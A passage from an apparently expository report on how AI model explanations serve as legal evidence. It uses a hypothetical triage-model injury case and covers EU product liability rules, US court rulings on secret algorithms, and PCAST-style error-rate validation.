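Even after a judge admits a claimant's expert analysis, the court usually still has to decide what the system did, whether it was defective or someone used it carelessly, and whether that caused the claimant's harm. A model explanation helps most with the first question. It can offer clues about a defect, but it can't show what would have happened to the person if the model had decided differently.

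### A patient ranked too low

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with chest pain. A nurse measures his blood oxygen at 88%, which is dangerously low, but the triage model that ranks waiting patients receives a reading of 98%. The model gives him an urgency score of 31 and puts him ninth in the queue. He waits three hours and suffers permanent heart damage.

The model adds 3 points for each percentage point that a patient's oxygen reading is below 100%. The average patient, at 94%, gets 18 points, while this patient got 6. An attribution with the average patient as its baseline therefore shows that oxygen lowered his score by 12 points, more than any other feature, so his lawyer knows to check the recorded oxygen reading against the nurse's notes.

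An expert can measure the effect of the error by entering the correct oxygen reading, 88%, and running the model again. Oxygen then adds 36 points instead of 6, and the patient's score rises from 31 to 61. The 12 points in the attribution don't measure this effect, because the attribution compares him with the average patient rather than with himself at 88%.

His place in the queue also depends on the other patients. If only one of the eight people ahead of him scored above 61, he would have been second. If all eight did, he would still have been ninth, and the wrong reading made no difference to his wait. The attribution is −12 in both cases, so the expert has to rerun the whole queue, including anyone who arrived while he was waiting.

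Suppose the rerun puts him second, and hospital records show that patients in second place waited about 15 minutes. Medical evidence must still show that earlier treatment would have helped. If studies find lasting damage in 50% of similar patients treated after three hours and in 20% of those treated within half an hour, early treatment would have spared 30 of every 50 patients who suffer damage after a long wait. The chance that he is one of them is:

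(50% − 20%) / 50% = 60%

That meets a more-likely-than-not standard. If early treatment cut the rate only to 30%, the chance would be 40% and he would lose, unless the local law compensates people for a lost chance of recovery. The calculation assumes that the patients in the studies resemble him and that early treatment harms nobody who would otherwise have been fine. Doctors and statisticians can dispute those assumptions, but an explanation of the triage model is not evidence for or against them.

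### A defect or a careless user

The attribution doesn't show how the wrong reading reached the model, or whether the fault lay with the software at all. There are several possibilities:

- The nurse typed 98 by mistake. The patient's case is then mainly against the hospital, although he could argue that safe software would have questioned the entry.
- The supplier's software misread the oxygen monitor. This is good evidence of a defect, and the monitor's own records could prove it.
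- The reading of 98% was right and the nurse's note was wrong. The model may still have ranked him too low, but proving a defect would take evidence of how it performs on patients with his condition.

The attribution is the same in all three situations, because the model received 98 each time.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

In the EU, the patient could sue the software's supplier under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they took reasonable care. Software counts as a product whether the hospital installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does an organisation that develops a product for its own use, which could include a hospital that builds its own triage model. If the hospital used someone else's model carelessly,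 the patient would normally sue the hospital under national negligence law instead.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. According to its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves. The woman whose bank refused her a loan therefore can't use the directive to recover the cost of the refusal, even if the bank's explanation was misleading.

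A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. The recitals add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A supplier therefore can't avoid liability by saying that nobody understands its neural network.

A bad explanation could itself be a defect. Suppose the triage screen shows the nurse "low priority: normal vital signs" when the model ranked the patient low because of his age. The nurse might have moved him up if the screen had given the real reason. Article 7 of the EU directive requires courts to consider a product's presentation and technical features, which should include this message. The supplier could reply that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. But its recitals apply that exclusion to the content of files such as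 e-books, and the faulty item here is the software that generates the message.

#### Disclosure under Article 9

The patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The nurse's note of 88% and the record of his wait would probably be enough. The court must then require the supplier to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document, and can order the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form.

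Under the recitals, this includes documents the defendant has to create by "compiling or classifying the available evidence". A summary of explanations that the supplier had already computed and stored would qualify. Running SHAP on the patient's case for the first time would produce new evidence, so the supplier could reasonably argue that Article 9 doesn't require it. The patient would do better to ask for the version of the model that ranked him, its inputs and the queue records. His own expert could then rerun the case without relying on settings the supplier chose.

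The hospital may hold some of those records, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the supplier in a country where courts rarely order third parties to produce documents, he may get the model but not the data needed to rerun the queue.

#### Presumptions under Article 10

The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 eases this burden with presumptions that the defendant can rebut.

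| What the court presumes | When | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | The supplier withholds the model that ranked the patient |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The software can't keep the logs that a safety law requires |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The software puts every patient with a heart monitor last |
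| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Heart damage follows a delay that the defect produced |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that what he can't prove is likely | Nobody can trace why a large network ranked him low |

A missing explanation doesn't by itself trigger a presumption of defect, because a supplier that never computed an explanation has nothing to withhold. This gives suppliers a reason to keep fewer records. Missing logs are a greater risk for them, because under the recitals, courts should presume a defect if a product can't log its operation as the law requires. The AI Act will require logging in emergency triage systems, but the EU has postponed that duty until at least December 2027. Until then, the patient would need to find another law that requires the logs.

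A poor explanation could help the patient argue that proof is excessively difficult. Suppose the supplier's chart indicates that oxygen hardly mattered, but a rerun with the correct reading moves him from ninth to second. The contradiction would support his claim that he can't establish what happened from the material he received. Under the recitals, he needn't explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove, but he must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. The rerun is good evidence that the wrong reading delayed him, though not that the supplier was responsible for that reading.

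The supplier might offer a clear explanation to argue that proof isn't excessively difficult. A court should accept this argument only if the patient's expert can test the explanation. If the supplier hands over a SHAP chart but not the model, the patient can't check the supplier's account of what happened.

To rebut a presumed causal link, the supplier could rerun the queue with the correct reading and show that the patient would have stayed ninth. A chart showing that oxygen contributed little to the score wouldn't be enough. If the average patient's reading were 97%, oxygen's attribution would be only −3, even though correcting the error would add 30 points. The supplier could also accept that the software delayed him and use medical evidence to show that he would have suffered the same damage anyway.

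Explanation methods may also affect another defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the supplier knew. If a published method would have revealed the fault while the supplier still controlled the software, the supplier can't claim this defence on the grounds that it never tried the method.

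#### Which products and countries the new rules cover

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products from 9 December itself uncovered, because the old law covers only products from before that date. The EU published a correction in May 2026.

The date a product reached the market determines whether the old or new rules apply. A triage system sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure duty or presumptions, even if it injures a patient in 2029. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules. According to the recitals, a software update or a model's continuous learning can count as one.

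Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and several look likely to miss the deadline. The law firm Reed Smith's summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). By late November Slovakia had also finished, but Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania had only drafts or bills, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products sold from 9 December. In other countries that miss the deadline, a patient may be unable to use the new presumptions against a private supplier.

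National differences may also affect how much a claimant has to prove. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". That would help patients, but the directive generally forbids member states to be more generous than it is, so courts may have to decide whether their wording is valid.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that someone was at fault, but it later withdrew the proposal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have asked AI providers for evidence and, in some circumstances, presumed causation. That presumption would have linked the defendant's fault to the system's output. In the triage case, a court could have presumed that careless use of the model led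 to the low rank, but the patient would still have had to prove that the low rank led to his heart damage.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal withdrawal followed that October. People whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive therefore have to rely on other laws, such as national negligence law and the GDPR, and on whatever access to evidence those laws give them.

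The withdrawal is still controversial. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act doesn't give injured people a claim for damages.

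### Getting access to secret models in the US

US courts have handled secret models in different ways. Houston's school district used a private company's secret algorithm to rate teachers partly on their students' test results. Education Week (2017) reported that the district could dismiss teachers over their scores, although neither the teachers nor the district could verify them. The teachers' union sued, arguing that this violated the teachers' constitutional right to due process.

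In *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas let the claim about unfair procedure go to trial. The judge didn't require the company to publish its scoring algorithm, reasoning that if a public employer's secret scoring denies people due process, the remedy is to stop the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district had said that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores. A teacher who found an error therefore had no practical way to get her score corrected. The district settled before trial, agreeing to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

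In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a judge's use of his COMPAS risk scores in sentencing him to prison. He argued that he couldn't contest their accuracy because the developer kept the method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of the scores and didn't order disclosure, noting that he could check his own answers and the public records used to produce the scores. It also required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges about the secrecy and other limitations, and said that the scores must not determine the sentence.

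Loomis could find an error in the inputs this way, but not in the calculation. The warning doesn't fix that, because a judge who knows the method is secret still can't tell whether a defendant's score is too high. Requiring the judge to give other reasons for the sentence protects defendants more, though it is hard to prove that the score had no influence on a judge who read it.

A New Jersey appeals court went furthest in requiring disclosure, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors wanted to use results from the DNA software TrueAllele, but its developer refused to release the source code on the defence's terms. The court held that an independent expert could examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the results. LexBlog quotes the court as saying that the right to present a complete defence "may be substantially compromised" without the code.

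The defendant had to show a particular need for the code. The court told judges to consider how specific the request is, whether expert testimony supports it and how to protect the developer's secrets. Criminal Legal News reports that the court wanted a protective order with "teeth", including possible criminal contempt. The developer had said one person would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. An expert can start with the parts most likely to matter, so the code's length is a poor reason to withhold it, though it does support letting the expert run tests as well.

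An order for source code alone would be much less useful for a neural network, because the code may only describe how to multiply and add numbers, while the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned weights. A lawyer who bases a request on *Pickett* should therefore ask for the weights, the code that prepares the inputs and a way to run the system.

The challengers in Houston, Loomis and Pickett all relied on constitutional rights against the government, which a patient can't invoke when suing a private supplier. In a federal civil case, the patient can instead request relevant, unprivileged information if the request is proportionate to the dispute, and the judge can issue a protective order for trade secrets. This discovery usually comes before the final ruling on the merits, so the patient doesn't first have to prove that the model was wrong.

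### When logs are better evidence than explanations

*Benavides v. Tesla* depended heavily on a car's recorded data. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and set compensation at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

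The car had sent data about the crash to Tesla's servers, but Tesla told the plaintiffs it couldn't find the data. Their expert later recovered a copy from the car's computer, and the plaintiffs used it to argue that the system had detected the parked vehicle but hadn't prevented the crash. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the car's automatic speed control.

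In disputes like this, a log is better evidence than a feature attribution. It can record whether Autopilot was on, what the car detected and when the driver pressed the accelerator. An attribution might show which parts of an image made the vision model recognise a vehicle. That would help if the model had failed to recognise the vehicle, but an attribution couldn't establish what the driver did.

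The log didn't settle whether the design was defective. The jury also heard evidence about how Tesla promoted Autopilot and whether the company should have let drivers use it on roads like this one. A log also doesn't always show why a system acted as it did. If it records an obstacle but no braking, an expert may need to read the control software or rerun the situation to find out whether the driver's foot on the accelerator prevented the car from braking.

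Another weakness of logs is that the defendant often controls them. A US federal judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the company that lost it, but only if the company intended to keep it from the other side. The EU directive doesn't require proof of intent when a defendant fails to disclose evidence, though a supplier could argue that deleted data is no longer "at its disposal".

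In the triage case, the most useful log would contain the reading the monitor sent, the reading the model received, every waiting patient's score and what the nurse saw on the screen. An expert could use it to trace the wrong reading and rerun the queue. If the log contained only the final rankings, the expert would have to guess what data the model received that night, even with a perfect explanation of the model.

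## Which validation each legal use requires

An explanation method that is right in most cases can still give the wrong reason for a particular decision. Forensic scientists face the same problem with fingerprints and DNA. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's science advisers, distinguishes two kinds of validity. A method has "foundational validity" if studies have shown that it is reliable enough for its intended use. It has "validity as applied" if someone used it reliably in the case at hand. PCAST matched these to Rule 702's requirements that a method be reliable and be reliably applied.

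The report doesn't bind courts. PCAST (2017) noted in an addendum that it had looked only at methods that compare samples, such as fingerprints or hairs, so applying the distinction to model explanations is an adaptation. The reasoning still applies, because nobody can judge how much weight to give a result without knowing how often the method is wrong.

### Validity in general

According to PCAST, a study that aims to establish a method's general validity should meet these conditions:

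- The test cases have known answers, resemble real cases and are numerous enough to give a useful error rate.
- The people doing the analysis don't know the answers.
- The researchers fix the design before they see any results.
- People with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the study.
- Other scientists can inspect the data and software.
- Separate groups repeat the work and reach similar conclusions.

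The FinRegLab study of credit explanation tools met some of these conditions, but it couldn't produce an error rate because the researchers didn't know the true reasons for the models' decisions.

PCAST also says that researchers can validate a method one step at a time if every step follows a fixed procedure, but have to test the examiners themselves if the method relies on their judgement. In one FBI study, 169 fingerprint examiners judged pairs of prints from a pool of 744.

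Explanation software follows a fixed procedure, but an expert chooses the baseline, the method and the grouping of features, and each choice can change the main reason. Testing the software step by step is therefore not enough, and researchers should test experts too. They could give 20 experts the same model and the same refusal, and count how many name the same main reason. If 11 name debt and 9 name credit history, the whole process may be unreliable even if the software calculates perfectly.

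Such tests are needed even when a method has a clean record in practice, because mistakes can go unnoticed. PCAST reports that a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases, because the FBI knew of only one mistake. He assumed that every mistake had been discovered. A bank would make the same error if it judged its refusal letters by the number of successful complaints, since most applicants can't check the reasons they receive.

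### Validity in the case at hand

According to PCAST, an expert who wants to show that a method worked in a particular case should disclose the procedure, results and working notes. The expert should also show that the test cases were relevant to the disputed one, and claim no more accuracy than the studies found. For a model explanation, disclosure means identifying the model version, inputs, baseline and settings so that the other side can repeat the calculation.

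Afroze, in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (2026), points out that researchers may have validated a different version of a system from the one that produced the evidence. Suppose a vendor tests its explanation software on a bank's model in January, and the bank adds ten overlapping measures of income to the model in March. The January results are then weak evidence about a refusal in April, even if the explanation software hasn't changed.

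Validation should therefore come with stated limits. In 2016 PCAST accepted some DNA software for mixtures from three people if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA, and wanted more evidence for other mixtures. A vendor of explanation software could similarly state that it had tested its product on tree-based credit models with up to 50 features. An expert who used it on a larger model would need new tests.

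### Calculating an error rate

Suppose researchers plant known reasons in 300 test refusals, and an explanation method names the wrong main reason in 12. The estimated error rate is 12/300, or 4%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because another 300 cases would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval, one of several standard calculations that PCAST accepts, gives a range:

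[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is 0.04, n is 300 and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 2.3% to 6.9%.

PCAST recommends telling jurors how high the error rate could reasonably be, using a one-sided 95% limit. With z = 1.645, that limit is 6.3% for the study. PCAST also thinks that a forensic method's rate of false matches should "certainly be less than 5 percent". The study's estimate is 4%, but it wouldn't establish that the true rate is below 5%. At the same error rate, the researchers would need about 1,300 cases to bring the upper limit down to 5%. The 5% threshold comes from criminal cases and has no legal force, so it would be a mistake to apply it automatically to a lender's letters.

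The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the researchers tested 100 applicants on each of three models, all 12 errors might come from one model. The method would then be wrong 12% of the time on that model and never on the other two. Three models are a very small sample for predicting how often the method will be wrong on a fourth.

PCAST recommends leaving inconclusive results out of the error rate, because the evidence that reaches a jury is usually a definite answer. If the software reported a tie in 100 of the 300 cases, it named a main reason in only 200, so 12 errors would give an error rate of 6%.

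#### Why the rate may not apply to another model

The interval allows for chance in the choice of test cases, but not for differences between those cases and the disputed one. Suppose the results break down like this:

| Type of planted model | Cases | Wrong main reason | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little overlap between features | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Heavy overlap between features | 50 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
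| All | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.9% |

If a bank's features overlap heavily, the relevant estimate is 20%, not the overall 4%, which depends on how many cases of each type the researchers happened to include. Afroze makes a similar criticism of the *Gissantaner* ruling, in which the appeals court accepted DNA software without requiring separate error rates for simple and complex mixtures.

An explanation method tested on typical borrowers may do worse on an applicant with a high income and no credit history, because the software has few similar people to draw on when it fills in missing values.

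Planted tests also tend to favour simple models. If researchers leave out models with joint effects to avoid arguing over how to divide the credit, they test the method on the models that least need it.

#### Why a 4% error rate doesn't make every answer 96% reliable

Software with a low overall error rate can still have a high error rate when it gives one particular answer. Suppose age is the main reason for 100 of 10,000 refusals, and the software correctly names age in 96 of them but also wrongly names it in 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 refusals. Of the 195 printouts that name age, 99 are wrong.

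PCAST gives a general formula for this calculation:

Chance that a positive result is right = B / (B + R)

B is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 96%/1% = 96. R is the number of cases in which age wasn't the main reason divided by the number in which it was, here 9,900/100 = 99. The result is 96/(96 + 99), or 49%. Even though the software names age in 96% of the cases in which age was the main reason, a printout that names it would fall just short of showing that age was more likely than not the main reason. The applicant would need other evidence, such as a rerun of her application with a different age.

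### Claims, tests and burdens for each use

The tests for an explanation should depend on what it is supposed to prove. In the table below, L marks what existing law requires, P marks what authors have proposed, and I marks an inference from the law and research described so far.

| Use | Claim | Tests that bear on it | Costliest error | Who should carry the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to an individual | This is what actually drove the decision about her (L) | Rerun her case with each reason changed; recalculate with the legally accepted baseline; check the wording (I) | Leaving out a reason she could have corrected or challenged (I) | The organisation that sends the notice (I) |
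| Regulator's file | The organisation knows what drives its model and where the model fails (P) | Compare the model with simpler ones; use several explanation methods (P); measure each method's error rate (I) | Approving a faulty model that affects many people (I) | The organisation that uses the model (P) |
| Bias audit | The tool selects some groups at lower rates than others (L in New York City) | Compare selection rates (L in New York City); rerun the tool without the suspected rule (I) | Clearing a tool that disadvantages a group (I) | The employer must obtain the audit (L in New York City) |
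| Expert testimony | A reliable method, reliably applied, supports the expert's opinion (L) | Measure error rates on similar cases; repeat the disputed calculation (P) | The jury believes a false reason (I) | The party that offers the expert (L) |
| Proof of causation | The harm wouldn't have happened without the fault (L in most injury claims) | Rerun the whole decision with only the fault corrected; add evidence about the harm itself (I) | The court mistakes a large attribution for a cause (I) | The claimant, unless a legal presumption helps (L) |

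The same 4% error rate has different consequences in each row. A lender that refuses 50,000 people a year would send about 2,000 letters with the wrong main reason. Regulation B requires accurate reasons and specifies no acceptable error rate. In a lawsuit over one refusal, a 4% rate could be low enough for the judge to admit the evidence, provided the test cases resembled the disputed one. The rate does little to establish causation, because even if the software correctly identified the model's main reason, the patient might have suffered the same harm anyway.

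Which error is worst also affects what testers should measure. For a refusal letter, they should measure how often the software leaves out a true main reason and how often it names a false one. They need both rates because a letter that listed every feature would leave nothing out but would be useless.

The burden of proof for notices is the least settled entry. In a US lawsuit, the applicant normally has to prove that the notice was wrong. But the lender has the model, the settings and the customer data, and can test its software once for all its notices. It makes sense to require the lender to keep the test results and show them to a regulator or court, even if the applicant still has to prove the wider claim.

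In lawsuits, Afroze would go further and count missing records against whoever offers the evidence. Courts would presume that evidence from a system is inadmissible if the system lacks the technical documentation that the EU AI Act describes. They would treat missing logs as a break in the chain of custody, the record of who handled an item of evidence. This would give developers a good reason to keep records. But Afroze wrote before the EU postponed those duties to December 2027, and accepts that US courts would need new law to adopt the idea. The presumption should apply only to a party that controlled the records. Otherwise an applicant could lose the right to use a bank's own printout because the bank didn't document its system.

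### No official pass mark

Regulators and standards bodies have described what good explanations need, but they haven't agreed on how accurate an explanation must be. NIST's 2021 report on explainable AI, which introduced the distinction between decision accuracy and explanation accuracy, makes explanation accuracy a principle but sets no minimum score for it.

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*. Its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on when they apply. It has a clause on evaluating explanation components, but its scope doesn't include setting a minimum accuracy for legal use.

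The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification defined a "rationale" as information on which the system based its decision, and a "justification" as information that would be enough to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. Either could count as an explanation. Under those definitions, a bank could call a sensible reason for refusing someone an explanation even if its model had based the refusal on something else. That wouldn't satisfy Regulation B or the EU court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet*, both of which require an account of what the lender or agency actually did.

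The draft also defined "behavioural accuracy", which is how closely the decisions predicted from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. It is useful for checking a rule such as "we refuse everyone with high debt and a short history". A statement that debt lowered a score by 85 points isn't enough to predict a decision, so this measure wouldn't be enough to test it.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposals for banks. It was published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views are the authors' own. They report that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and they think the acceptable level of each depends on the context.

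One proposal is for supervisors to require banks to set their own standards for each use and document how they met them. For complex models, banks might have to use several explanation methods. This is flexible, but it lets a bank choose its own pass mark. Supervisors could limit that freedom by making banks set the standard before testing and report the error rate whether or not they pass.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would also let banks use some models that fall slightly short of the standard, if these perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, banks might have to test the model's consistency often, add human oversight and be ready to switch it off. They argue that a ban would keep banks from using models that manage risk better. That is a good reason for a supervisor to relax its own requirements, but applicants would still have a separate right to accurate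 reasons.

A format for explanations isn't enough. In an example from insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat, an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The statement is easy to read, but the customer can't check it or know what it means without the baseline. A better standard would require the insurer to state the baseline and give the result of rerunning the model with a changed input, such as the premium with a clean driving record.

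Supervisors are also developing their own explanation tools. In August 2025 the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub started Project Noor with the Hong Kong and UK financial regulators to build prototypes for use in supervision, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025). Those tools will need the same tests as a bank's, because a wrong explanation can mislead a supervisor too.

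### Should the law require readable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. According to Oh, her main objection is that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model. With an interpretable model, an applicant can read the calculation that decided their case, so nobody has to prove that separate explanation software described it accurately.

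Law professor Brandon Garrett and Rudin apply this argument to criminal justice in *The Right to a Glass Box*. They want a presumption in favour of models that lawyers, judges and jurors can understand, and would require the government to justify any exception. They also dispute the common belief that opaque models are more accurate.

The evidence on whether complex models are more accurate than interpretable ones is mixed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a report involving Canada's banking supervisor that found complex models don't always predict better. In Thackshanaramana's tests, the best tree-based model was about four percentage points more accurate than logistic regression, but logistic regression is only one kind of interpretable model, and a better-designed one might be as accurate as the tree-based model.

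Interpretable models also don't remove every dispute about reasons. Anyone can read the loan scorecard, but its formula doesn't determine whether debt or credit history was the main reason, because that depends on the baseline. A scorecard with 40 features and many joint penalties may be readable only to specialists. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

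Leonelli thinks the choice has often disappeared for language models: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes using the language model to read documents and fill in facts such as income, residence and employment. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect each other's probabilities, would then do the reasoning and return inconsistent facts to the language model for rechecking. A language model would also put the result into words. Someone refused a benefit could challenge a particular fact or link in the diagram.

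This design is promising because the part that makes the decision stays open to inspection. But the language model could still misread a payslip, and if the wrong income looked plausible, the network would reason correctly from the wrong figure. Leonelli describes the step from text to facts as the most uncertain part of the system. An auditor would have to measure that step's error rate separately.

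A ban on opaque models for every use is therefore hard to defend, but the case for making organisations justify choosing one is strong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers could have to show how much a complex model improves on simpler ones. A lender can easily run that comparison for credit scoring because the data is already in a table. If the improvement is negligible, the lender has little reason to give applicants an explanation that might be wrong when it could give them a simpler model's actual rule.

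### Should courts accept tested post-hoc explanations?

Oh replies to Rudin that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world. If people accept a simple model that roughly fits reality, he sees no reason in principle to reject a simple explanation that roughly fits a complex model. In both cases, users should know where the approximation fails and test what it predicts.

His main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained a model to recognise the disease in images and used explanation methods to see which parts of the tissue mattered. The explanations led them to measure how close fat cells were to the clusters of cells that produce insulin. These measurements provided the evidence, showing that the distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes after the researchers accounted for age, sex and body mass index.

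Lawyers can use explanations in the same way. An attribution might point an expert to the career-gap rule in the hiring tool discussed earlier. The expert could then rerun the tool without that rule, and the result would be the evidence even if the attribution was inaccurate.

Oh's argument is weaker when the explanation itself is the evidence. A scientist can accept a model as a rough guide to the world, but a lender has a duty to describe a calculation it controls and can repeat. Oh limits his defence to science and to models researchers can access. He acknowledges that he hasn't turned his conditions into measurable criteria, so a judge couldn't use them to decide whether a 4% or 20% error rate is acceptable.

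### Should regulators judge systems by their results?

Someone could also test whether the system makes good decisions instead of relying on explanations. PCAST's approach to fingerprint examiners supports this. Researchers can't directly observe how an examiner thinks, so they give many examiners prints with known sources and count the errors. Oh describes a similar view from the philosopher Juan Durán, who holds that a reliable process can justify a belief even when nobody can fully explain how it works.

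*The Case Against Explainability* argues that requiring a judge or official to give reasons can improve the decision, because someone who expects to defend a decision tends to think more carefully. Using software to explain a model's output afterward doesn't improve the output in this way. The paper finds that explanations to the public are poor at improving decisions, protecting fair procedure and respecting people's autonomy, but good at making the decision-maker seem authoritative. They could therefore persuade people to accept bad decisions.

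This objection is serious when nobody can check the explanation. It is less convincing for a statement such as "with a lower debt ratio you would have received the loan", which an auditor can test and an applicant can use to find an error. A duty to explain may also improve decisions indirectly, because a bank that knows it will have to tell applicants about an embarrassing feature may leave it out of the model.

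Testing a model's results is the best approach for a bias audit, where the claim is about selection rates, and for deciding whether a triage model ranks patients safely. It works less well for individual refusals of credit, partly because a lender can't count its mistakes among the people it refused. A good average record also wouldn't reveal that the lender had entered a debt ratio of 45% for an applicant whose ratio was really 30%. An accurate refusal letter that gave the recorded figure would let her correct it.
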